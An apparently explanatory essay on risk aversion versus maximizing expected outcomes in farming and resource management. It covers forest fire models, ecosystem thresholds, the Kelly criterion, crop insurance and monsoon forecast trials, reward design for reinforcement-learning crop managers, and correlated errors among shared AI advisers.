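Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argued in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that maximizing yield exposes a forest to very large fires even if the forester knows the spark probabilities and makes no mistakes. In their version of the model, the best patch size is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so patches are a hundred times larger where sparks are a thousand times rarer. As a result, fire sizes follow a power law, in which very large fires are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

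They then made the forester risk-averse. Instead of average yield, the forester maximizes the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^α ÷ α

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1 this is the same as maximizing yield. Lower values of α give more weight to large losses. At α = −3, the score is −0.33 if nothing burns, −2.7 if half the forest burns and −333 if 90% burns. The forester therefore moves firebreaks into the quiet areas to break up the largest patches.

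Large fires became much rarer and total losses disappeared. On a 128-by-128 grid, the mean yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with α = −3 (a 0.4% decrease) and to 0.888 with α = −5 (1.8%). These decreases are small because the highest yields are all close together. Near the best layout, moving a few firebreaks barely changes the average yield but can change the worst fire a lot.

Newman and colleagues say that risk aversion could reduce average yield by more in other models, including a version of the forest where firebreaks take up more land. They also only conjecture that the risk-averse layout copes better with unexpected sparks and faulty firebreaks. This is plausible because smaller patches limit the damage from any spark, and the eleven-patch example behaves this way. But risk aversion protects against large losses that the model can represent. If seed companies' models in the 1960s had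 not included a new fungus, risk aversion would not have led them to avoid Texas cytoplasm.

Neither paper is good evidence about real forests. Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "at best remotely connected with forest management." In the model of Newman and colleagues, fires above a given size become eight times rarer when that size quadruples, but only about twice as rare in the records of real fires that the paper cites. The model does establish that a high average can depend on details of the hazard that the average doesn't reveal. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly respond by accepting a design that yields somewhat less than the peak.

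### When smoothing brings collapse

Penalizing variance to prevent large, harmful swings can backfire if the system has a threshold, as Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) found in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. They simulated a lake, a fishery and a rangeland, each of which can shift into a worse lasting state, and compared ordinary management with management that reduces variation over periods of a few years.

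The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square meter enter each year, and above 1.84 grams it turns cloudy and stays cloudy. A sewage plant manager adjusts each year's discharge slightly to offset recent shocks. This reduces variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increases it over longer ones. As a result, the lake turns cloudy at a lower phosphorus load.

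In the fishery, Carpenter and colleagues tried two kinds of smoothing. One manager dampened the environmental shocks directly, which is rarely possible in practice, and the other adjusted the catch to keep it steady. In both cases, the fish population collapsed at a lower harvest rate than without smoothing. Steadying the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, which put further pressure on the fish.

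In the rangeland simulation, the manager steadied the supply of grass by controlling woody plants with fire, cutting or herbicides. Grass then disappeared at a lower cattle density, and woody plants took over. When the manager instead reduced the slow swings and allowed larger fast ones, grass stayed abundant at every cattle density simulated. Holling had described a similar loss of resilience on African ranches that replaced bursts of grazing with constant grazing.

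Slow swings endanger a stock more than fast ones because the stock accumulates shocks over time. For example, two series of yearly shocks might each have a standard deviation of 1. In the first, every year is independent. In the second, each year has a correlation of 0.8 with the year before, so the typical change from one year to the next is less than half as large. But over ten years, the shocks in the first series mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 3.2. Shocks in the second series cancel less, so their sum has a standard deviation of 7.4 and the stock is much more likely to cross a threshold.

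In linear systems, reducing variance at some timescales raises it at others, a theorem control engineers call Bode's law or the waterbed effect. This happens because the total of the logarithm of variance across all frequencies stays the same. If variance starts out equal at every frequency and a manager halves it across half of them, it must at least double on average across the rest, so total variance rises by at least 25%. Ecosystems aren't linear, and Carpenter and colleagues say no equally complete theory exists for them.

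Smoothing also hides an early warning sign, because variance usually rises as an ecosystem approaches a threshold. In Australia's Goulburn-Broken catchment, stability concealed a slower problem. Irrigation farmers there specialized in high-value crops and became good at handling the usual swings in weather and prices, while salt built up in the groundwater and brought the whole region close to a threshold.

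Carpenter and colleagues studied only three models, all with thresholds built in, and in each one the manager smoothed the supply by intervening in the ecosystem itself, so their simulations don't show that all smoothing is harmful. A farmer who stores feed in good years and uses it in bad ones also steadies the supply, but puts no extra pressure on the land. The policies that made the model ecosystems more resilient also made them less predictable from year to year, and people have good reasons to want predictable harvests.

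Minimizing variance and building resilience can require opposite decisions. Suppose a fishery takes 20 tonnes a year from a stock of 100 tonnes, and a bad year cuts the stock to 60. Taking 20 tonnes again keeps the catch steady but removes a third of the remaining fish. Taking the usual fifth of the stock reduces the catch to 12 tonnes but leaves more fish to recover. An AI system that penalizes variation in the catch would take 20 tonnes, unless its objective also gave enough weight to the fish left in the water.

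## When is maximizing the mean the right choice?

The case for maximizing the mean is strongest where many independent results add up. Suppose a thousand farms like the manager's all plant only crop A, fail independently and share their grain. Their combined harvest averages 900,000 tonnes with a standard deviation of about 9,500 tonnes, or 1%. Even a year three standard deviations below average brings in more than 870,000 tonnes. If every farm split its land between A and B, the average would be only 825,000 tonnes. The cautious plan would do worse in practically every year, because each farm would give up grain for protection that sharing already provides.

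Many of the decisions AI systems make are small and numerous. Alibaba's restocking controller, for example, makes over a million separate ordering decisions, and no single one matters much. If each result had a standard deviation as large as its mean and all were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be only 0.1% of its mean. But a correlation of just 0.01 between results would raise that to 10%, so the case for maximizing the mean depends far more on independence than on the number of decisions.

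### Caution inside an average

Maximizing an average can also lead to cautious choices, depending on what is averaged. Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes to the planner, Σ p × u(x), where p is an outcome's probability, x is its size in tonnes and u(x) is its value. If u is concave, each extra tonne adds less value than the one before, so losing 100 tonnes reduces value by more than gaining 100 tonnes increases it.

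A short calculation shows how much caution this produces. Close to the mean m,

u(x) ≈ u(m) + u′(m) × (x − m) + ½ × u″(m) × (x − m)²

Averaging over all outcomes removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average zero, and turns the last one into ½ × u″(m) × variance. The certainty equivalent, the sure harvest that would be exactly as good as the gamble, is then

certainty equivalent ≈ mean − ½ × a × variance

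where a = −u″(m) ÷ u′(m) measures the planner's risk aversion. For the manager's three plans it gives:

| Plan | Mean | Certainty equivalent, a = 0.001 | Certainty equivalent, a = 0.003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All A | 900 t | 855 t | 765 t |
| Half and half | 825 t | 811 t | 783 t |
| All B | 750 t | 739 t | 716 t |

The split is better than all-A once a exceeds about 0.0024. In *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, Harvey (1986) lists subtracting a multiple of the variance among the usual ways to handle uncertainty, but objects that it doesn't address what an institution's attitude to risk should be, so someone still has to choose a.

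The approximation is also poor for large losses. Suppose the manager's utility is the logarithm of the grain available. Under the formula, planting only A is the better choice, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a manager with no reserves should never accept a 10% chance of no harvest. With 500 tonnes in reserve, the same manager should prefer planting only A to the even split, because the exact certainty equivalents are 844 and 812 tonnes, respectively. To decide how cautious to be, an AI system therefore needs information about both the crops and what the farm has to fall back on.

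### Sharing one risk among many people

Risk does less total harm when more people share it. If n people own equal shares of a farm, each bears 1/n of the swings and 1/n² of the variance, so their combined harm from risk is ½ × a × variance ÷ n. With a = 0.003, the risk of the all-A plan is as bad for a single owner as losing 135 tonnes a year. For a hundred equally risk-averse owners, it is as bad as losing 1.35 tonnes a year between them.

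Arrow and Lind (1970), in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, used this reasoning to argue that governments should judge public projects on expected net benefit alone. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes them as saying that the result comes from spreading a risk among many people, not from pooling many investments. It can therefore hold for a single large project.

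Foldes and Rees set out the conditions for the theorem in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*. The government must collect all the benefits, pay all the costs, and pass on the difference through taxes. The returns must be statistically independent of people's other income, and each person's share must shrink toward zero as the population grows. A textbook chapter, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem*, warns that these assumptions aren't innocuous, citing Foldes and Rees's argument that independence may be impossible in many cases.

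Farming often breaks the independence condition, because a drought that ruins the harvest of a shared farm also lowers its owners' incomes from their own fields. If a project's returns have a covariance c with each owner's other income, the total cost of risk includes an additional term, a × c, which doesn't shrink as the number of owners grows. Environmental damage can break the condition about shares, because the loss isn't always divided among the people affected. If a lake with a million residents around it turns cloudy, each resident bears the full loss of the clear lake.

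### Storage and insurance

A farm with no partners can still use good years to cover bad ones. Suppose the manager plants only A and keeps 350 tonnes of feed in a barn. One good harvest feeds the herd and refills the barn, so the herd goes short only when A fails two years running, which has a 1% chance in any year. The even split has the same 1% chance of a shortfall, but its average harvest is 75 tonnes lower. Storage is therefore the better choice if its yearly cost is less than the value of 75 tonnes, or about 21% of the stored grain. Its failures are worse, though, because the herd gets nothing, while the split still yields 150 tonnes when both crops fail. The 1% figure for storage also assumes that a failure one year doesn't make another more likely the next. If one failure raised the chance of another the next year to 40%, the chance of a shortfall would rise to 4%.

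Insurance can provide the same protection as the split. A policy that supplied 350 tonnes whenever A failed would have a fair premium of 35 tonnes a year, less than half the tonnage lost by splitting.

Insurance also changes what farmers plant. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in 250 villages in Telangana, India, in 2022. In 50 of them, they offered farmers a policy that paid out if the monsoon came late, up to $190 for a delay of 30 days or more. They measured investment with an index that combined land cultivated, cash crops and spending on inputs. Insurance raised investment by 0.24 standard deviations among farmers who expected an early monsoon, which means a good season, and by 0.17 among those who expected an average one. Farmers who expected a late monsoon didn't change their investment in response.

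The insurance covered only a late monsoon. With that risk covered, the more hopeful farmers shifted toward the choices that would maximize expected income. In July, heavy floods hit the area. Burlig and colleagues found little evidence that insurance changed harvests or welfare, probably because the floods hit the insured group especially hard. Insurance against one hazard can lead farmers to put more money at risk from another.

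### Ruin and compounding

Pooling across years works only if the farm survives to the next year. Suppose a riskier plan raises yearly profit by 5% but carries a 1% chance each year of permanently bankrupting the farm. Over thirty years, the farm has a 26% chance of failing, and its expected total profit is 27.1 years' worth at the old rate instead of 30. The plan looks better if the planner considers only one year, because expected profit for that year rises by about 4% (1.05 × 0.99 ≈ 1.04). Here, as in the model of farmland that can collapse, maximizing the mean is the right choice when the planner calculates it over the whole period.

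When gains and losses multiply, a longer horizon doesn't strengthen the case for maximizing the mean. Suppose a farmer's only asset is a store of seed. Each year, sown seed multiplies by 3 or by 0.2 with equal odds, and seed left in the store keeps perfectly. Sowing everything multiplies the store by (3 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 1.6 on average. But a good year followed by a bad one multiplies it by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the typical factor is √0.6, or about 0.77, per year. If the farmer sows half, the store doubles in a good year and shrinks to 0.6 of its size in a bad one. This lowers the mean factor to 1.3 but raises the typical factor to √1.2, or about 1.10.

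| Share sown | Mean factor per year | Typical factor per year | Mean store after 20 years | Typical store after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.15 | 1.10 | 16 | 6.2 |
| 37.5% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 58 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.10 | 190 | 6.2 |
| 75% | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1,690 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 0.77 | 12,100 | 0.006 |

The seed store starts at 1 in every row. A farmer who always sows everything has a 75% chance of ending up with less seed than at the start, and fewer than 1% of such farmers reach the mean of 12,100. A few enormous stores account for nearly all of that mean. An AI system told to maximize the expected store would sow everything whether it planned one year ahead or twenty.

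The typical factor comes from logarithms. The store after many years is a product of yearly factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and over a long period that sum settles close to the number of years times the average logarithm. The plan with the highest average logarithm therefore almost surely ends up ahead of any other fixed share. The engineer John Kelly derived this rule for gamblers in 1956. If a good year has probability p and increases what the farmer sowed by a fraction g, while a bad year destroys a fraction l of it,

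best share to sow = p ÷ l − (1 − p) ÷ g

Here that is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.375, as shown in the second row of the table. Sowing too much is more dangerous than sowing too little. If the chance of a good year is really 40%, a farmer who sows 37.5% still gains about 1% a year, while one who sows half loses about 3%.

Dan Cohen's 1966 ecology paper *Optimizing Reproduction in a Randomly Varying Environment* uses the same mathematics to explain why many seeds of desert annuals stay dormant even in a wet year. If every seedling dies in a dry year and dormant seeds survive, l is 1, and the best share of seeds to germinate is slightly below the probability of a wet year. If 60% of years are wet and each seed that germinates in a wet year produces 50, the best share is 59%. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average in return for more reliable growth.

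Sharing the harvest also affects whether farmers should sow everything. If two farmers with independent fields sow everything and divide the harvest equally each year, their typical factor is 1.11, slightly better than a lone farmer's best. With ten farmers it is 1.53, close to the mean of 1.6. But if every drought hits all ten fields, the typical factor falls back to 0.77.

### The dispute over ergodicity

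The physicist Ole Peters has argued that examples like the seed store reveal an error in the foundations of economics. In *Ergodicity Economics*, he starts from a coin toss in which heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40%. Wealth grows by 5% a round on average, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. A quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over a long time for one individual, so wealth in this game isn't ergodic.

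*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) describes the difference in terms of the order of two limits. In the seed example, growth is 1.6 a year if the number of farmers goes to infinity before time does, and 0.77 if time goes first. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) concludes that the expected gain needn't match what a player gains over time, because one person lives through time and not through all possible outcomes. It recommends using the growth rate instead, which introduces the logarithm without appealing to psychology. Peters's *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) went further, saying that expected utility theory itself assumes ergodicity. The mathematics wasn't new, and *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) quotes Peters crediting Kelly with the growth criterion and calling his own contribution modest.

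Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that expected utility assumes nothing about time. It ranks gambles, including ones that a single person faces once, and nobody has to receive the average. They also gave a case in which maximizing growth is a bad choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent after three. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000. B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, yet A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare disaster is so extreme. That disaster would be almost certain over a million rounds but is very unlikely in three.

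Another of their objections matters more for farming. People consume along the way, so they want to avoid deep temporary falls in income as well as end up rich. The manager's herd needs 350 tonnes every year, and a long-run growth rate doesn't reflect that need.

The two sides also disagree about an experiment by Meder and colleagues, in which people made 312 choices where gains and losses were added to or subtracted from their money and 312 where their money was multiplied by some factor. People were more cautious in the multiplicative choices, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues answer that the experiment paid out only a final amount based on ten randomly chosen rounds, so analyzing each choice separately was a mistake. People may also have been more cautious because multiplicative gambles are harder to assess.

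Doctor and colleagues are right about the theory. A planner with logarithmic utility sows 37.5% of the seed without assuming ergodicity, and expected utility also allows other attitudes to risk, including ones that prefer process B. Peters's warning is still useful against the cruder practice of maximizing expected wealth or expected tonnes directly when each year's result multiplies the next. Bouchaud and Farmer, in *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, also reject parts of Peters's critique but take the failure of ergodicity seriously, and they connect it to the unequal distribution of wealth.

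### Can better forecasts replace diversification?

Forecasting crop failures can greatly raise the average harvest, but a forecast has to be nearly perfect to protect the herd as well as planting both crops does. Suppose the manager plants only A unless a forecast predicts that A will fail, and then plants only B. If the forecast predicts 70% of A's failures and gives no false alarms, the average harvest is about 950 tonnes, compared with 825 for the split. But the chance of a shortfall is 3.7%, compared with 1% for the split. Even a perfect forecast of A's failures would only match the split's 1%, because B also fails in a tenth of the years when the manager switches to it.

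The Telangana trial tested, in another 100 villages, a forecast that predicted the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. By the researchers' count, the forecast would have been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years. In 2022 it correctly predicted an average start. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon responded to the good news by cultivating 21% more land and spending 31% more on inputs. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to add a crop they hadn't grown the year before, with no sign that they dropped old ones. Farmers who had expected an early monsoon cut their land by 22%, and some may have moved into business outside farming. The forecast thus changed how much farmers risked, and those who got good news diversified their crops while investing more.

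On average, the forecast raised food consumption by 7% and a welfare index by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just statistically significant, and the food result is no longer significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

The July floods also showed the limits of a forecast that covers a single hazard. More than half the farmers reported losses from flooding or storms. Those who had invested more because of the good news earned no more profit on average. Among farmers who escaped the floods, however, the same group produced 57% more than comparable farmers without the forecast. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the changes in planting. A second crop that tolerates waterlogging might have helped in the floods, whether or not anyone had predicted them.

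J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* reports that the trial helped inform government decisions to send forecasts to more farmers. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's local start to 38 million farmers in 13 states. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built these forecasts. They compared the AI models with what a sensible farmer already knows, including whether the rains have begun. In one region, for example, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after June 26, but the chance is 42% for a farmer who knows it hasn't started by June 26.

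Beyond one week ahead, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat this baseline. Aitken and colleagues therefore blended two of them, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with the statistical model of farmers' expectations. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blend's error score was about 15% better than the baseline's at one week, and it stayed slightly better out to four weeks. In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend predicted the pause well, and its error score that year was about 20% better than the historical dates' score.

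The forecasts gave probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can bear. A 30% chance that early rain will give way to a dry spell may be too much for a family that lives off one field but acceptable to one with a salary. Aitken and colleagues also prove that an accurate forecast can make a risk-averse farmer better off while lowering the farmer's expected income. For example, a farmer warned of possible drought might buy hardy seed that yields less in a normal year. Evaluators who measured only average yield or profit would then count a useful forecast as a failure.

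Official forecasts can still be wrong. In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department introduced its own AI monsoon model (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). That month the department also predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, by May 26, five days ahead of the usual date (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). It came late (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins under El Niño*). One miss is weak evidence about a model's average accuracy, and the date for Kerala is a poor guide to the rest of India. But good average accuracy would not have helped a farmer who had staked everything on early rain that season.

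Forecasts and diversification also work on different timescales. Four weeks' notice helps a farmer decide when to sow and which seed to buy, but farmers would have to plant alfalfa years ahead for corn to benefit as it did in the Ontario trial. American growers also could not have learned about race T from a rainfall forecast.

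## What do AI crop managers optimize, and what if many farms use the same one?

Farmers decide for themselves how to act on a monsoon forecast, but researchers are also training AI systems to make farming decisions, chiefly how much nitrogen and water to give a crop and on which days. They do most of this training in crop simulators because trial and error in a real field would take too long. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) estimated that an irrigation controller making one decision a day in an orchard would need 384 years to learn its task.

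### How a season becomes a score

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, set up the task in a way that later studies have copied. The DSSAT simulator models corn growing in Florida or in Zaragoza, Spain, one day at a time. Each day the agent receives 28 numbers describing the weather, plants and soil, 12 of which a farmer could realistically obtain. It then picks one of 25 actions, which combine five doses of nitrogen (0 to 160 kg per hectare) with five of water (0 to 24 mm). The simulator calculates the next day's conditions, and the process repeats until harvest.

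The reward for the whole season is

reward = w₁ × Y − w₂ × N − w₃ × W − w₄ × L

where Y is the grain harvested, N the nitrogen applied, W the irrigation water and L the nitrate that leaches out of the soil and can pollute rivers. The agent pays for nitrogen, water and leaching day by day and earns the crop revenue at harvest. To represent profit, Tao and colleagues set w₁ at $0.158 per kilogram of grain, w₂ at $0.79 per kilogram of nitrogen and w₃ at $1.10 per millimeter of water on a hectare. They set w₄ to zero. Leaching had a price in only one of their five versions of the reward.

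*CROPS* (2024) reports results for Florida corn with the same prices:

| | Nitrogen | Water | Yield | Profit per hectare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed schedule | 360 kg/ha | 394 mm | 10,772 kg/ha | $984 |
| Agent trained on profit | 200 kg/ha | 120 mm | 10,852 kg/ha | $1,425 |
| Agent trained with free nitrogen | 19,920 kg/ha | 108 mm | 10,865 kg/ha | about −$14,000 |

The agent trained on profit earned $441 more than the fixed schedule, and $428 of that came from buying less nitrogen and water. Another agent was trained with free nitrogen, so its reward did not penalize extra fertilizer. It applied nearly 20 tonnes per hectare, equal to the maximum dose on about 125 days, and got 13 kg more grain.

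All of these rewards also omit the condition of the soil after harvest. The simulation stops then, so an agent can leave the soil acidic or short of nutrients without lowering its score.

The reward also doesn't account for how much results vary from year to year. Tao and colleagues simulated a single season at each site, 1982 in Florida and 1995 in Zaragoza. The agent's training therefore didn't include bad years in which extra water or fertilizer would have protected the crop, so part of the $428 saving may come from giving up that protection. On the first day of a 200-day season, their daily discount factor of 0.99 gives the harvest only 13% of its full weight, which makes early spending look less worthwhile than it is.

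Some studies add other terms to the reward. *NDRL* (2025), which manages cotton, rewards yield and penalizes crop stress. This protects the plants during the season, but the reward still doesn't account for the soil afterward.

### Wrong readings and missing readings

An agent can also fail because its information is poor. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, added errors to the readings that a trained agent received in the Florida corn task. Temperature errors of ±2°C cut its profit by 11.9%, rainfall errors of ±10% cut it by 7.1%, and both together cut it by 20%. Errors in soil moisture and sunlight each cut it by less than 1%. Yang then trained a new agent on clean readings for the first 800 of 2,000 simulated seasons and on increasingly noisy ones after that. Temperature and rainfall errors together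 cut this agent's profit by only 5.6%.

This test changed the sensor readings but not the weather, so it shows robustness to faulty sensors, not how the agent would do in a hotter year. Yang reports mean returns over five training runs but gives no figure for the worst seasons. The reward formula includes nitrate leaching, but the reported Florida profit equals grain revenue minus nitrogen and water costs to the cent, so leaching apparently had no weight. In Zaragoza, the new agent grew 5.6% more corn than the best earlier method but earned 3.7% less. Some of the study's figures are inconsistent, such as a failure rate of "23%" for three runs out of five, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

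In *To Measure or Not*, Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025) had an agent decide both how much nitrogen to apply and what to measure. The agent manages Dutch winter wheat for 47 weeks. Each week it can apply up to 60 kg of nitrogen per hectare, with a limit of 200 kg for the season, and can measure the crop or soil. The reward is in kilograms of wheat. It subtracts 2 for each kilogram of nitrogen, 10 for each trip to spread it, and from 5 (leaf area or soil moisture) to 25 (the weight of the plants) for each measurement. They trained the agent on odd years between 1990 and 2022 and tested it on even ones.

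| What the agent could observe | Median yield | Width of the middle half of results | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crop measurements, free | 7.86 t/ha | 0.96 t/ha | 6.99 to 9.44 |
| Crop measurements it paid for | 7.46 t/ha | 1.09 t/ha | 6.45 to 9.13 |
| Only growth stage and weather | 7.21 t/ha | 3.82 t/ha | 0.93 to 8.81 |
| Nothing (a fixed schedule) | 7.30 t/ha | 1.09 t/ha | 6.55 to 8.65 |

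An agent that can't measure the crop has a median result only 3% below that of an agent that pays for measurements. But its results vary more than three times as much, and the fixed schedule has both a higher median and less variation. The figures combine ten training runs with sixteen years of weather, so some of the agent's variation may come from runs that went badly. The agent that pays outperformed the fixed schedule by a modest 160 kg of wheat per hectare a year. At the listed prices, its measurements cost the equivalent of about 75 kg, nearly half that gain.

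Every trained agent used the full 200 kg of nitrogen, so the legal limit, not the price of fertilizer, determined the total. In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025), from the same group, instead optimize how well the crop uses its nitrogen. This discourages waste, but a crop can score well while drawing down nitrogen already stored in the soil, leaving less for the next crop.

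### More crops and more years

*WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) presents a simulator with 23 annual crops and two perennials, pears and jujubes, whose treatment in one year affects later harvests. Standard learning methods beat a schedule that alternated nitrogen and water over one season of wheat, but they couldn't match a similarly simple schedule over three seasons of jujubes.

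Users of the WOFOSTGym crop simulator can add penalties to an agent's reward. In a potato test, Solow and colleagues rewarded yield and subtracted 10,000 points if fertilizer washed off the field. The penalty made runoff rarer, but the trained agent still caused some, even when it could observe both the rainfall and the fertilizer on the surface. The simulator doesn't yet support crop rotation.

*AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did include a rotation. The team trained small language models as crop managers in three simulators. In one task, the model chooses whether to plant corn or soybeans, and in which week, for each of 19 years. Soil conditions carry over between years, so a choice that damages the soil can lower later revenue. But the reward is gross revenue, which ignores the cost of inputs, and it doesn't count the soil's condition after year 19. On a scale where a scripted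 corn-soybean rotation scores 1, the trained models scored 1.07.

Their single-season tests, with profit as the objective, give better evidence of robustness. Models trained only in normal weather and allowed to reason before acting produced higher profits than conventional neural networks in drought, wet, hot and cold conditions. The difference was equal in value to between 1.2 and 3.5 tonnes of crop per hectare. A model trained only on yield also improved at other objectives, such as profit or saving water, when its instructions described them. An owner may therefore be able to change what such a manager optimizes by rewriting its instructions.

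Two other results are less encouraging. When Gui and colleagues withheld the readings that show whether the crop needs water or nutrients, the trained model's average score dropped from around 5 to 0.9, below the untrained model's. And in four of six cases, a model trained in one simulator did worse in another than the untrained model, so training in a simulator might also make a model worse in a real field.

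Gui and colleagues report means with a standard deviation over three training runs, which measures variation from training rather than from weather. Solow and colleagues report that the best agent in one barley test averaged 4.4 tonnes over 15 seasons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across seasons. None of the rewards in these simulators would make an agent prefer the steadier of two policies with the same mean.

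### Tests on real crops

Solow and colleagues write that practical use of reinforcement learning in farming is limited to controlled settings such as greenhouses. Ding's irrigation controller is an exception. It was trained in a simulator fitted to two months of soil data and then watered six almond trees for 15 days, using up to 9.5% less water than a standard method based on evaporation. Its reward penalizes soil that is too wet or too dry and otherwise favors using less water. If a soil model predicts that an action would take moisture outside the safe range, the system uses the standard method instead. The trees stayed healthy, though 15 days is too short to show an effect on the almond harvest.

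*Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato* describes a longer trial of a different kind of AI, which predicts soil moisture and then searches for the best irrigation plan. Over three years, it saved about 33% of the water without significantly reducing yield. In the one year with severe heat, yield per unit of water remained comparable to that of fully irrigated plants. This is more useful evidence than a good result in two mild weeks, although yield per unit of water can stay the same even when yield falls.

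*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) compared a machine-learning nitrogen fertilizer plan with agronomists' usual practice at five wheat sites. Yields didn't differ significantly at any site, but at one the protein content fell from 12.2% to 11.5%. Millers want at least 13%, and late-season nitrogen raises protein more than it raises yield. In some of the test scenarios, reviewers had to restore or keep a late dose for the sake of protein, although yield alone would not have justified it.

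Other researchers test algorithms on data from past field experiments. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) let learning algorithms choose among the nitrogen rates used in US corn trials from 2014 to 2016 and scored each choice by the profit from the actual harvest. This avoids a simulator's errors, but it treats each group of plots as a separate decision, so it doesn't account for how one year's fertilizer affects the next year's soil. Wageningen's CropGym, a model trained in a simulator, was due for wheat trials in Lithuania in April 2025, according to Wageningen University & Research's *AI in farming is useful for looking ahead 50 years*.

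### Setting fishing quotas

Fishery models show more clearly how the time horizon changes what an optimizer does, because they include the stock from the start. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a fishery whose stock can sustain a catch of at most 1 unit per period. An agent that maximizes each period's profit catches 1.5 units per period, the most the simulation allows, and empties the fishery in about 15 periods.

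Agents that plan ahead behave very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) trained one on a fishery for which the best policy was already known mathematically. That policy is to stop fishing whenever the stock drops below a certain level. The agent learned to do the same, and above that level it left slightly more fish than the best policy would. The one-period objective, rather than reinforcement learning, caused the collapse in the first example.

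Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, studied a harder case, walleye in Alberta's lakes. In their model, about one year in forty produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish. They trained neural networks and tuned simpler rules on 1,000-year simulations, with three different objectives.

When the objective was total catch, policies that fished in bursts and policies that fished steadily did almost equally well. The best rule caught 253 units on average, a neural network caught 250, and taking a constant 13% of the vulnerable fish each year caught 237, about 6% less than the best rule. With a mildly risk-averse objective, the optimized policies all moved close to that constant rate, which then scored as well as they did. A constant rate takes fewer fish when the stock is low, unlike a constant catch.

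When the objective counted only large fish, the third one tested, a network that could also observe the average weight of the fish scored about 30% higher than the other policies. It stopped fishing after a big hatch, waited roughly a decade for the fish to grow, and then caught most of them in a short burst. This is a good way to catch trophy fish, but the long gaps between catches make it a poor way to supply a market every year.

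### One adviser for every farm

These rewards all measure results for a single farm or fishery. They don't account for many farms using the same system and making the same mistake in the same year. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, and Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed it formally in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

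Suppose 100 farmers choose their own seed, and each chooses badly in one year out of ten, independently of the others. A shared AI adviser chooses badly in only one year out of twenty, but for every farm at once. Each farmer halves the risk of a bad year by following the adviser. But if the region can cope with no more than 20 farms failing in the same year, that limit would be exceeded less than once in a thousand years when farmers choose for themselves, and once every twenty years on average when they all follow the adviser. An AI system trained to raise each farm's expected profit would still rate the switch as an improvement.

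The example is extreme because a real adviser would receive different soil and weather data from each farm and give different advice. Researchers have to measure how much the errors coincide, and so far the best measurements come from language models answering questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, by the same arithmetic that limits the value of extra plots. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

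Farms that use different models can still get the same bad advice, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Farmers who each buy the best adviser available may therefore get similar errors even from different suppliers.

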